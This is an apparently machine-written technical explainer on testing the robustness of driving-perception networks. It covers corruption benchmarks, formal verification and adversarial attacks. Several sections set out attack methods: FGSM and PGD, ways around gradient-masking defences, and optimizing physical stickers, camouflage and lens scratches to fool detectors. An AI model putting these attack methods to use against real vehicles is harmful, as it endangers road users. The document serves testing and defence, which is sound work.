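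Without sensor noise, anyone who knows $\varepsilon$ and $C_f$ could remove the haze completely by solving the formula for $x$. But a real camera's sensor adds noise after the light has passed through the haze. Solving for $x$ divides that noise by $1-\varepsilon$, which makes it ten times larger at $\varepsilon = 0.9$. Differences in $x$ smaller than the amplified noise are then hard or impossible to recover.

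The formula also applies the same haze to every pixel. Real haze hides distant objects more than near ones, so a uniform test is probably too mild for far-off pedestrians or too harsh for close ones.

### Known gaps and unknown errors

Information theory offers a way to compare missing values with wrong ones. Suppose someone sends a long string of bits. In the binary erasure channel, a textbook model, 10% of the bits arrive as blanks, so the receiver knows which ones are missing. In the binary symmetric channel, 10% arrive flipped, with 0 in place of 1 or 1 in place of 0, and nothing marks them. The capacity of a channel is the largest amount of information per transmitted bit that can get through with as few errors as the sender likes, given the best possible code. For an error rate of $p = 0.1$, the capacities are

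$$C_{\text{erase}} = 1-p = 0.90,$$

$$C_{\text{flip}} = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.53.$$

About 900 of 1,000 bits arrive intact in both channels, but with flipped bits the receiver has to work out which 100 are wrong, which uses up about 470 bits of capacity. The difference in capacity is larger at $p = 0.5$, where erasure still leaves a capacity of 0.5 but flipping leaves none, because the received string then has no relation to the original.

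For images, this is only an analogy, because a street scene is not a coded message and a perception network is not the best possible decoder. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, which often reveals where an error is. A single white pixel on dark asphalt is almost certainly wrong, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, will usually repair it. Missing data in real images is also often unmarked, as when a dead pixel reads black. Still, the analogy supports giving the network the camera's record of its dead pixels.

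### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C so that researchers could test classifiers on the same set of corruptions. It contains 15 types, each at five severities, applied to the validation photographs of ImageNet:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

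Researchers are not supposed to train on these 15 corruptions, because a network can learn to handle a particular corruption without becoming more robust in general. They can tune a network before the test on four extra types, including speckle noise.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. The benchmark therefore divides a network's errors by those of a baseline, the early convolutional network AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

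$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{base}}}.$$

Here is an example with invented error rates for one corruption:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 20% | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 215 |
| Baseline | 60% | 70% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 390 |

The corruption error is 215/390, or about 55%, so the network makes a little over half as many mistakes as the baseline. The mCE is the mean corruption error over all 15 types.

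A low corruption error can come from high accuracy on clean images alone. Suppose the network in the example gets 10% of the clean images wrong and the baseline 45%. The relative corruption error subtracts these rates at each severity and so compares only what the corruption added:

$$\frac{215 - 5\cdot 10}{390 - 5\cdot 45} = \frac{165}{165} = 100\%.$$

The corruption cost both networks the same number of percentage points. The network's whole advantage was there before the test began.

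In tests published in 2019, ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105%, so corruptions reduced its accuracy slightly more than they reduced AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement in mCE up to ResNet came from better accuracy in general. Architecture could still help, since ResNeXt-50 had almost the same clean error as ResNet-50 but a relative mCE of 88.6%.

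The relative version is also biased, because it favors networks with high error on clean images. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 percentage points, while ResNet-50's can rise by 76.1. A network that got every clean image wrong would score a perfect zero, because its error could not rise. Both measures should be reported with the plain error rates. The results for each corruption are also needed, because ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted glass blur.

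A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a network's output stays stable across a sequence of slightly changed images. When an object grew or shrank slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-18 changed its top label between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. A car's camera produces this kind of sequence whenever the car approaches something.

### Pedestrians in haze and out of focus

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to object detection, including Cityscapes street scenes. The standard detectors it tested performed much worse on the corrupted images. Average scores like these don't show what happens to an individual pedestrian, which *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) examined for several person detectors.

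One study used images from stereo cameras, which give the distance to each point as well as its colour, to simulate haze and defocus more realistically than a formula that treats the whole image alike. In some cases, detectors' performance collapsed after a change that people could barely see. Simpler tests without distance data could sometimes predict how a detector would cope with the realistic versions, which is useful because most image collections lack that data.

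The damage haze does to a detector can be measured by the increase in false alarms that engineers would have to accept to keep detecting real objects. The detector gives each box a confidence score, and the system ignores boxes below a chosen threshold. If haze lowers the score for a real pedestrian, engineers can lower the threshold to keep the detection, but more false boxes will then get through.

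Pezzementi and colleagues show images in which, after moderate blur or haze, the detector MS-CNN could still find a pedestrian only by accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms. If the system had started with one false alarm in 10,000 images, it would now have to accept between one in every ten images and ten in every image. A car that brakes for false alarms couldn't operate at that rate, so in practice it would miss the person. These images show the largest changes, not the average. They establish that such failures exist but not how common they are, which a safety engineer would still need to know.

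### Searching for the smallest failure

Five severities give only a rough idea of where a network starts to fail. DeepCert, a tool by Paterson and colleagues, instead uses binary search to find the smallest severity that causes a wrong label on each image, separately for haze, contrast and blur. It first tests the middle setting, $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The search continues between 0.5 and 1 if the label is still right, and between 0 and 0.5 if it is wrong. Each further test halves the interval, which is narrower than 0.002 after nine tests. The network fails on the image at the upper end of the interval, so an engineer can see how thick the haze has to be to cause an error.

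The search relies on the assumption, which may be false, that a network that answers correctly at 0.5 also answers correctly at every lower setting. If the network failed between 0.30 and 0.35 but recovered by 0.5, the search would move upwards and miss the failure.

For haze, DeepCert can close this loophole with a solver-based proof that, like OccRob's, covers all settings from 0 up to a limit. Paterson and colleagues did this for 30 images of a speed-limit sign on two small networks, and the proof and the binary search gave the same threshold every time. This agreement is encouraging, but the networks were far simpler than a car's detector, and such solvers handle only certain types of network and modification.

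The network that was most accurate on clean images of German speed-limit signs was not the most accurate in thick haze. One convolutional network recognized 98.8% of the clean signs and another 98.4%, but the second was more accurate when the haze level exceeded about 0.7. The amount of haze a network could withstand also had little relation to the perturbation budget it could withstand. For one sign, the smallest $L_\infty$ change that caused an error was 0.002 for both small networks, but one withstood haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23.

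Signs for 50 km/h seemed almost immune to haze, even at $\varepsilon = 1$, where the image is a single flat colour. This probably shows a lack of robustness, because both convolutional networks labelled a blank image as "50 km/h". Their correct answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ were therefore lucky guesses and should not count as passes.

### Which architectures resist Gaussian noise

Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 ready-trained image classifiers with and without Gaussian noise and compared networks that differed in only one design choice. Four choices went with better resistance:

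- a larger first filter, or larger patches in a vision transformer
- a lower input resolution
- average pooling instead of max pooling
- ordinary supervised training instead of CLIP, a method that trains a network to match images with captions

Averaging explains much of this. The mean of $n$ independent errors has $1/n$ of the variance of a single error, so a filter that averages $k$ by $k$ pixels reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of about $k^2$. Shrinking an image has the same effect if the program smooths it first. Going from 384 to 224 pixels on a side this way leaves about a third of the noise variance in each pixel.

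Pooling layers combine several neighbouring values into one. Suppose four equal values each have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Average pooling reduces the noise's standard deviation to $\sigma/2$ and adds no bias. Max pooling keeps the largest value, which the noise has usually pushed up, so the result is too high by about $\sigma$. When Kim and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in ResNet-50, accuracy on noisy images rose from 27.3% to 43.1% for aircraft types but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for bird species.

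The case for larger patches is weaker than the rankings suggest. The study measures robustness by how many places a network climbs among the 1,174 when noise is added. One transformer with patches of 32 pixels climbed 506 places, while its twin with patches of 16 pixels climbed 375:

| Vision transformer (base size) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches, 224-pixel images | 79.2% | 62.2% | 375 |
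| 32-pixel patches, 224-pixel images | 74.9% | 58.4% | 506 |
| 16-pixel patches, 384-pixel images | 81.1% | 60.2% | 152 |

Both 224-pixel versions lost about 17 percentage points, and the one with smaller patches was still more accurate under noise. The network with larger patches gained more places in the ranking mainly because it started near the bottom. The evidence for lower resolution is better in this group, because the 384-pixel version was the most accurate on clean images but fell behind its 224-pixel counterpart under noise. Kim and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in filter size or resolution, and larger filters and smaller images did raise accuracy on noisy images.

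CLIP transformers may be sensitive to noise because of how their input images are rescaled. Preprocessing divides an image's values by a fixed number before the image enters a network. CLIP uses a smaller number than many supervised networks, which makes the noise up to 1.91 times as large at the input. Kim and colleagues consider this the main reason for the sensitivity. However, their argument relies on an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, and a network could learn smaller weights that cancel the scaling.

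These results concern labels for whole photographs. A pedestrian far down the road may be only a few pixels wide, and the averaging that removes noise would blur that person into the background. Lowering the resolution could therefore hurt a car's detector more than it helps.

### Synthetic and real corruptions

Nearly all these tests use corruptions generated by a program. These corruptions are easy to produce and repeat, but a network that withstands synthetic fog may not withstand real fog.

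An early large comparison was discouraging. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on altered images and on new, unaltered photographs. They first removed the effect of general accuracy. If $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from a model with accuracy $a$ on the original test set, then a model's effective robustness is

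$$\rho = a_{\text{new}} - \beta(a_{\text{original}}).$$

If models with 80% accuracy on the original test set usually reach 68% on a new one, a model that scores 80% and 70% has an effective robustness of two percentage points. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. This shows that robustness to synthetic corruptions hardly helps with ordinary new photographs. It leaves open whether synthetic fog can stand in for real fog, because ImageNetV2 doesn't consist of foggy or noisy pictures.

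Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made that comparison more directly, for segmentation. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on Cityscapes images with the ImageNet-C corruptions, and also on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated how closely the scores of the different networks went together:

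| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicted results in real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person. Synthetic fog predicted results in real fog poorly, and a transparent layer of frost predicted them better. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter, while a night scene is dark and contains headlights, glare and sensor noise.

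Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers needn't go out to photograph such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison and the conclusion in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. The figures don't fully support the conclusion, because they cover only the middle severity and one pair of data sets. A correlation also measures only whether networks that score well on one test tend to score well on the other. It could be high even if every network lost ten percentage points in synthetic snow and thirty in real snow.

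General accuracy may also account for part of the agreement. A better segmentation network tends to do better on almost any street scene, with or without snow. Taori and colleagues subtracted this effect, but Agnihotri and colleagues did not. That difference, along with the different tasks and test images, could explain much of the gap between 0.759 and 0.24.

Engineers choosing among segmentation networks can reasonably use synthetic snow as a first test to narrow the candidates. To claim that the chosen network works in fog or at night, they need to test it on real images of those conditions. Even for snow, only tests on real images can measure how much accuracy the network will lose.

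## Adversarial perturbations: changes computed against the network

Unlike fog or sensor noise, an adversarial perturbation comes from a search. A program uses the network's responses to find a change that causes an error. The result depends on how much of the image the program may change and how much information about the network it can use, so testers have to decide both before they start.

### What a test must fix first

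A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can change, knows and wants. In digital tests, a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ usually limits the change. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also requires every pixel value to stay between black and white. A common $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, which lets a pixel value of 100 change to any value from 92 to 108.

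Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguish attackers by what they know:

| Attacker | Available knowledge | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | the whole network, including its weights | follow the gradient |
| Transfer | a similar network | attack that network and reuse the images |
| Score-based | the confidence in each class | try changes and compare the scores |
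| Decision-based | only the final label | try changes near the point where the label switches |

The gradient gives the rate at which the network's error changes with each pixel, and attacks that use it are much more effective. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network was 46% accurate under white-box attacks, which use its gradients, and more than 64% accurate under weaker attacks without access to them. Manufacturers can and should run white-box tests on their own networks, because other tests partly measure how well they have kept the weights secret.

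An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In a test on ImageNet, an untargeted attack might only change the label from one breed of dog to another. Tests of driving perception need attack goals that matter for driving. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on these systems, includes such goals as hiding a real object, creating a false one and making the car drift out of its lane.

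### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It has four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and calculate the loss, a number that rises as the probability of the correct label falls.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but the weights stay fixed.
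3. Keep only the sign of each entry, which shows whether raising or lowering that pixel increases the loss.
4. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction.

As a formula,

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the original image with true label $y$, $J$ the loss and $\theta$ the network's weights.

Suppose a classifier takes three grey pixels and computes the score $0.02x_1 - 0.01x_2 + 0.03x_3 - 6.3$, where a positive score means "pedestrian". For pixel values of 100, 150 and 200, the score is 0.2. To lower it, FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. With a budget of 4, the pixels become 96, 154 and 196, the score falls to −0.04 and the classifier no longer reports a pedestrian. Of the eight ways to move all three pixels up or down by 4, only this one changes the label.

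The score fell by 0.24, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' sizes. If an image has $n$ values and the weights have an average size of $m$, the same step changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 times as many values as the example, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is the main reason adversarial perturbations exist. FGSM raised a simple linear classifier's error rate on handwritten threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph by altering each pixel by about one brightness level.

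In a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. A deep network is only roughly linear near an image, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that its output is less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This contradicts an assumption behind the linear explanation, although FGSM still works on many networks. It also means one large step may miss an error that several small steps would find.

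### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recalculates the gradient after each small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed one if a step takes it outside the allowed range. For a pixel that was originally 100, a budget of 4 allows values from 96 to 104. If a step of 2 takes the pixel from 97 to 95, the projection returns it to 96.

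PGD can stop at a change that is worse than all its neighbours but not the worst within the budget. Testers therefore run it several times from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the resulting changes lay far apart but produced similar losses. They conjecture that other attacks using only gradients won't find changes much worse than those PGD finds. The experiment doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change that all the runs missed.

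### Attacking detectors and segmentation networks

A classifier gives one label, so an attack only has to change that label. An object detector may produce several overlapping boxes for the same pedestrian and keep the one with the highest confidence. Suppose the boxes have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the detector discards any box below 0.5. If an attack suppresses only the first, the detector reports the second instead. To hide the pedestrian, the attack has to push all three below 0.5, whereas creating a false pedestrian takes only one box above 0.5.

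An attack on a segmentation network can have to make it mislabel millions of pixels in a single image. Plain PGD raises the average loss, which it can do by increasing the loss on pixels that are already mislabeled, without changing any more labels. SegPGD and CosPGD, two attacks designed for segmentation, give more weight to pixels that the network still labels correctly.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* applied these attacks and plain PGD, with 20 steps each, to 76 segmentation models. Almost all the models failed completely at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, so comparing their robustness also requires smaller budgets. The benchmark tested its 61 object detectors only with general attacks that work on every design. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores may overstate robustness because attacks tailored to each detector might find more errors.

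An attack that changes the labels of most of the sky sharply lowers the segmentation score, but one that erases a single distant pedestrian from the segmentation barely changes it. A safety test should therefore include attacks aimed at particular road users.

### When an attack finds nothing

An attack may miss errors because its search was poor. One common cause is gradient masking, where the gradient gives no useful direction even though the network makes errors within the perturbation budget.

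Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network. A very small change to a pixel usually does not alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation. But changing a pixel from 103 to 105 moves its rounded value from 96 to 112, so small perturbations can still cause errors even when PGD fails to find them.

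*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of gradient masking and a way around each. For operations such as rounding, the attack runs the network normally but calculates the gradient as if the rounding were absent. If a defence changes the image at random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. Long chains of computation can make gradients vanish or explode, and the attack avoids this by searching over a different set of variables.

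"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's attacks broke one of these partly and six completely, leaving the six with between 0% and 9% accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did not mask its gradients and kept 47% accuracy under attack.

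Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack finds more errors than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network does better than a white-box attack.
- Even with an unlimited budget, the attack fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

The unlimited budget is a particularly simple check because it lets the attack replace the whole image. If the network still appears robust, the attack must be flawed. But the absence of all five signs does not prove that the search was good.

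### AutoAttack

PGD can fail even without a deliberate defence. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 3 and the only other class a score of 1, so the correct class has a probability of 88%. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the other class's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found this effect in a published defence. Dividing the scores by a constant restored the gradients and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

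They also proposed a loss that depends on the ratio of score differences:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. It remains −0.5 if every score is 100 times larger.

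The standard AutoAttack test combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with the new loss. They start with steps of twice the budget and halve them when progress slows. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can still find errors when gradients are masked. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

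Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robustness than the papers had reported, and the gap exceeded 10% for 13 networks. The same settings worked for every network, so a researcher is less likely to choose a weak attack by accident. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack as a further sign of masking, and reports such gaps in two published defences.

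AutoAttack can also miss errors, and its developers offered it as a minimum test. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), it overestimated the robustness of several networks. The paper also describes extreme gradient masking in a network that starts with a denoising stage, even though no part of that stage prevents gradients from being calculated. A tester who changes a detector's preprocessing should therefore repeat the standard attack and also design new ones for the changed system.

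### Proving that no perturbation works

Formal verification, which OccRob applies to occlusions, can also prove that no change within a perturbation budget causes an error. In the three-pixel example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 0.06. With a budget of 3, no change can lower the score by more than 0.18, so the score stays above zero and the label cannot change.

Deep networks are harder to verify. Some tools calculate a range for each unit and pass the ranges from layer to layer, which is quick but can make the ranges too wide. If two units both carry the value of the same pixel, which lies between 96 and 104, their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats them separately allows anything from −8 to 8. The tool may then fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Exact tools consider the combinations of on and off ReLUs. If 50 ReLUs could be either, there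 are up to $2^{50}$ combinations (about a million billion), although good tools rule out many at once.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) found that verification worked only for small networks or with approximate bounds. The field now has an annual competition with common file formats and automatic scoring. Verification tools can also make mistakes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists 437 results from one tool as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. The organizers hope to eventually require a proof that others can check whenever a tool reports that a network is robust.

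Attacks and verification can be used together to bound worst-case robustness. If an attack causes errors on 40 of 100 images, a verifier proves 35 others robust and neither settles the last 25, worst-case robustness on these images is between 35% and 60%. The attack alone would give only the upper limit. The proofs apply only to those images, that norm and that budget, so they don't cover a new street scene or a sticker. Randomized smoothing can give guarantees that hold with high probability.

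### When a change within the budget is not harmless

Tiny changes to an image do not change the right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues note that an 8-bit image discards all differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to them. Whether a larger change alters the right answer depends on its direction as well as its size.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip modified in four ways, each with an $L_\infty$ size of 240/255. The fruit is still recognizable after Gaussian noise, motion blur or a change of colour saturation, but the fourth modification turns the picture into one of a different class. Because all four modifications are the same size, no limit on $L_\infty$ size can allow the first three and exclude the fourth.

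Their alternative, Projected Displacement, measures how far a change moves the image towards another class:

$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Each $u$ is an unsafe direction, meaning that a large enough change along it alters the true label. The product $\langle \delta,u\rangle$ is the distance $\delta$ moves in that direction, and $g(x,u)$ is the distance at which the label would change. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the only unsafe direction is brightening the first, which changes the label at 10. Brightening either pixel by 8 has an $L_2$ size of 8, but the threat is 0.8 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.

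In practice nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so the method estimates them from training images of other classes. It separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity. It can also account for some parts of an image mattering more than others, which would be important for a distant pedestrian only a few pixels wide. But if the training images lack a relevant class or view, the method may treat a dangerous change as harmless.

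With a large budget, a network can also score well by ignoring changes that matter. The numbers 30 and 80 on a speed-limit sign differ in a few strokes. If the budget is large enough to turn a 30 into an 80, a network can pass the test only by reading the resulting 80 as 30. The usual score for worst-case robustness would count this as a success, because it measures whether the label stays the same. A tester can check for this fault by changing the digits and requiring the label to change with them.

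### Stickers, patches and marks on the lens

An attacker who wants to change individual pixels in a car's camera images has to intercept the images before they reach the network. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one such attack, which intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Physical attacks don't need this access because they alter the car's surroundings or the camera itself.

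The survey's examples include stickers on signs, patterns printed on clothes, images projected onto traffic signs, and road patches disguised as stains. These attacks usually limit the perturbation's area rather than its norm. The pattern may be conspicuous, as long as people don't recognize it as an attack.

A pattern computed for one digital image may fail when printed. The printer cannot reproduce every colour, sunlight changes the contrast and the camera blurs fine detail. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sticker 20 cm wide appears about 20 pixels wide from 10 metres away but only 5 from 40 metres. Viewing it from 60 degrees to the side halves its apparent width.

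Attackers allow for this with a method called Expectation over Transformation. Instead of optimizing the pattern $p$ for one view, they optimize its average effect over many:

$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[J(\theta, t(x,p), y)\big].$$

Each $t$ places the pattern in the scene with a distance, angle, brightness and printing error drawn at random from the distribution $T$. At every step, the program averages the gradients over several views and then adjusts the pattern. It therefore searches for the worst-case pattern as measured by the average effect over views. A patch that works in 80% of simulated views may still fail when seen from the direction a car approaches, and $T$ may leave out conditions such as rain.

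Unlike a patch on a road, which can mislead every passing car, a mark on a camera lens affects only one car but stays with it wherever it goes. Earlier researchers placed a translucent printed sticker on a lens to mislead image classifiers and object detectors. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) instead uses a small scratch, designed in advance, to shift a network's estimates of distance. The attacker needs access to the car only once. Tests with randomly scratched lenses, such as the camera-failure tests of Ceccarelli and Secci, may miss a scratch designed to cause a particular error.

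### Searching for harmful fog and snow

The same search can adjust the settings of a weather simulator. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) optimized the brightness and direction of snowflakes and the random pattern that forms artificial fog. They also optimized elastic distortion, which moves each pixel a short way, JPEG compression, and a striped texture called Gabor noise.

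Random versions of the new modifications hardly affected the classifiers, but optimized versions caused confident errors. In the snow example, the flakes became fainter during optimization, so light snow in a harmful pattern misled the classifier more than heavy random snow. The severity of a natural corruption is therefore a poor predictor of the errors it can cause in the worst case.

To compare networks, Kang and colleagues measured accuracy at six strengths of each attack and divided the total by the best results of networks trained against that attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as those specialists. The last column averages the scores for fog, snow, elastic distortion, JPEG, Gabor noise and a further norm, $L_1$, which adds up the sizes of all pixel changes:

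| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under $L_\infty$ | Average over six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Against $L_\infty$, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against $L_\infty$, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against $L_2$, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training with the larger $L_\infty$ budget instead of the smaller one improved the network's $L_\infty$ score but made it worse against the other attacks, so a tester using only $L_\infty$ would have chosen the wrong network. Training against $L_2$ helped more broadly but did not substantially improve the result for fog.

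Optimized fog is useful for finding a network's weaknesses, but it does not show how often they would cause errors in real fog. Real fog is not optimized to fool a network, and the simulator may produce patterns that real fog never forms. If an optimized pattern causes an error, engineers still need to find out whether similar patterns occur on the road.

### Attacks on driving perception in 2025 and 2026

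Attacks increasingly take the car's movement into account. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker covers a vehicle with a fixed pattern that shifts the three-dimensional box a camera-based detector draws around it. As the viewing angle changes, the vehicle appears to cut into the victim car's lane, and the victim car brakes. To design the pattern, the attacker needs access to the perception network or a similar one, but not to the software that predicts movement and plans the route.

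Systems that use several cameras can still be attacked. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) develops camouflage against detectors that combine several views into a top-down map, and also proposes the method as a tool for testing and training such detectors.

Other attacks interfere with the camera's hardware. *AD²* (2026) simulates an acoustic attack by blurring the images and an electromagnetic attack by adding coloured stripes, then applies both to systems that steer directly from camera input. Because the acoustic attack blurs images, an existing blur test may give useful evidence about it if the type and strength of the blur match.

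There is less evidence from real vehicles than the number of attacks suggests. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and found that most used recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests. Only six attacked the step that combines data from different sensors. Sixteen proposed defences that rely on several sensors, often without showing that these would stop the attack they described. Khan and colleagues' own attack, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals, was also tested only in simulation.

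*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested its attack physically on a Donkey Car, a self-driving model car. Such a test includes a real camera and real movement, but it cannot reproduce the speed, distances or sensors of a full-sized car. *Beyond Crash* also argues for judging attacks by how the vehicle drives as well as by errors in single frames.

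## The geometry that links noise to adversarial perturbations

A network can give the right answer despite heavy, visible noise and still fail after an adversarial change too faint to see. A detector simple enough to analyze by hand behaves the same way, and its arithmetic explains much of what researchers have measured in deep networks.

### One detector, three families

Suppose a linear detector takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), every pixel is either +0.5 or −0.5. The detector multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a pedestrian if the score is above 0:

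$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i .$$

A pixel contributes +0.005 if it has the same sign as its weight and −0.005 if it has the opposite sign. In this image 5,500 pixels match and 4,500 don't, so the score is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes some contributions up and others down. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation of the score is

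$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.1^2} = 0.1 .$$

The score usually stays between 4.9 and 5.1. An error would require the score to move 50 standard deviations from its mean, which has a probability of about $10^{-545}$.

An adversarial perturbation uses the weights to lower every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and raise every pixel with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so 10,000 changes lower it by 5. The score reaches the threshold of 0, and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian.

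A tester can imitate information loss by setting 10% of the pixels to 0, a neutral grey. If the 1,000 pixels are chosen at random, about 550 of them match their weights and 450 don't, so the score falls by about 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, to about 4.5. If the tester erases 1,000 matching pixels instead, the score falls by 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, to 0. An attacker who can also choose the new values needs only 334 pixels to remove the whole score, because changing a matching pixel from +0.5 to −1, or from −0.5 to +1, lowers the score by 0.015 instead of 0.005.

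| Modification | $L_2$ size | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | about 10 | 5 ± 0.1 |
| Chosen change of 0.05 per pixel | 5 | 0 |
| Random 10% erased | 15.8 | 4.5 ± 0.15 |
| Worst 10% erased | 15.8 | 0 |
| Worst 334 pixels replaced | 27.4 | −0.01 |

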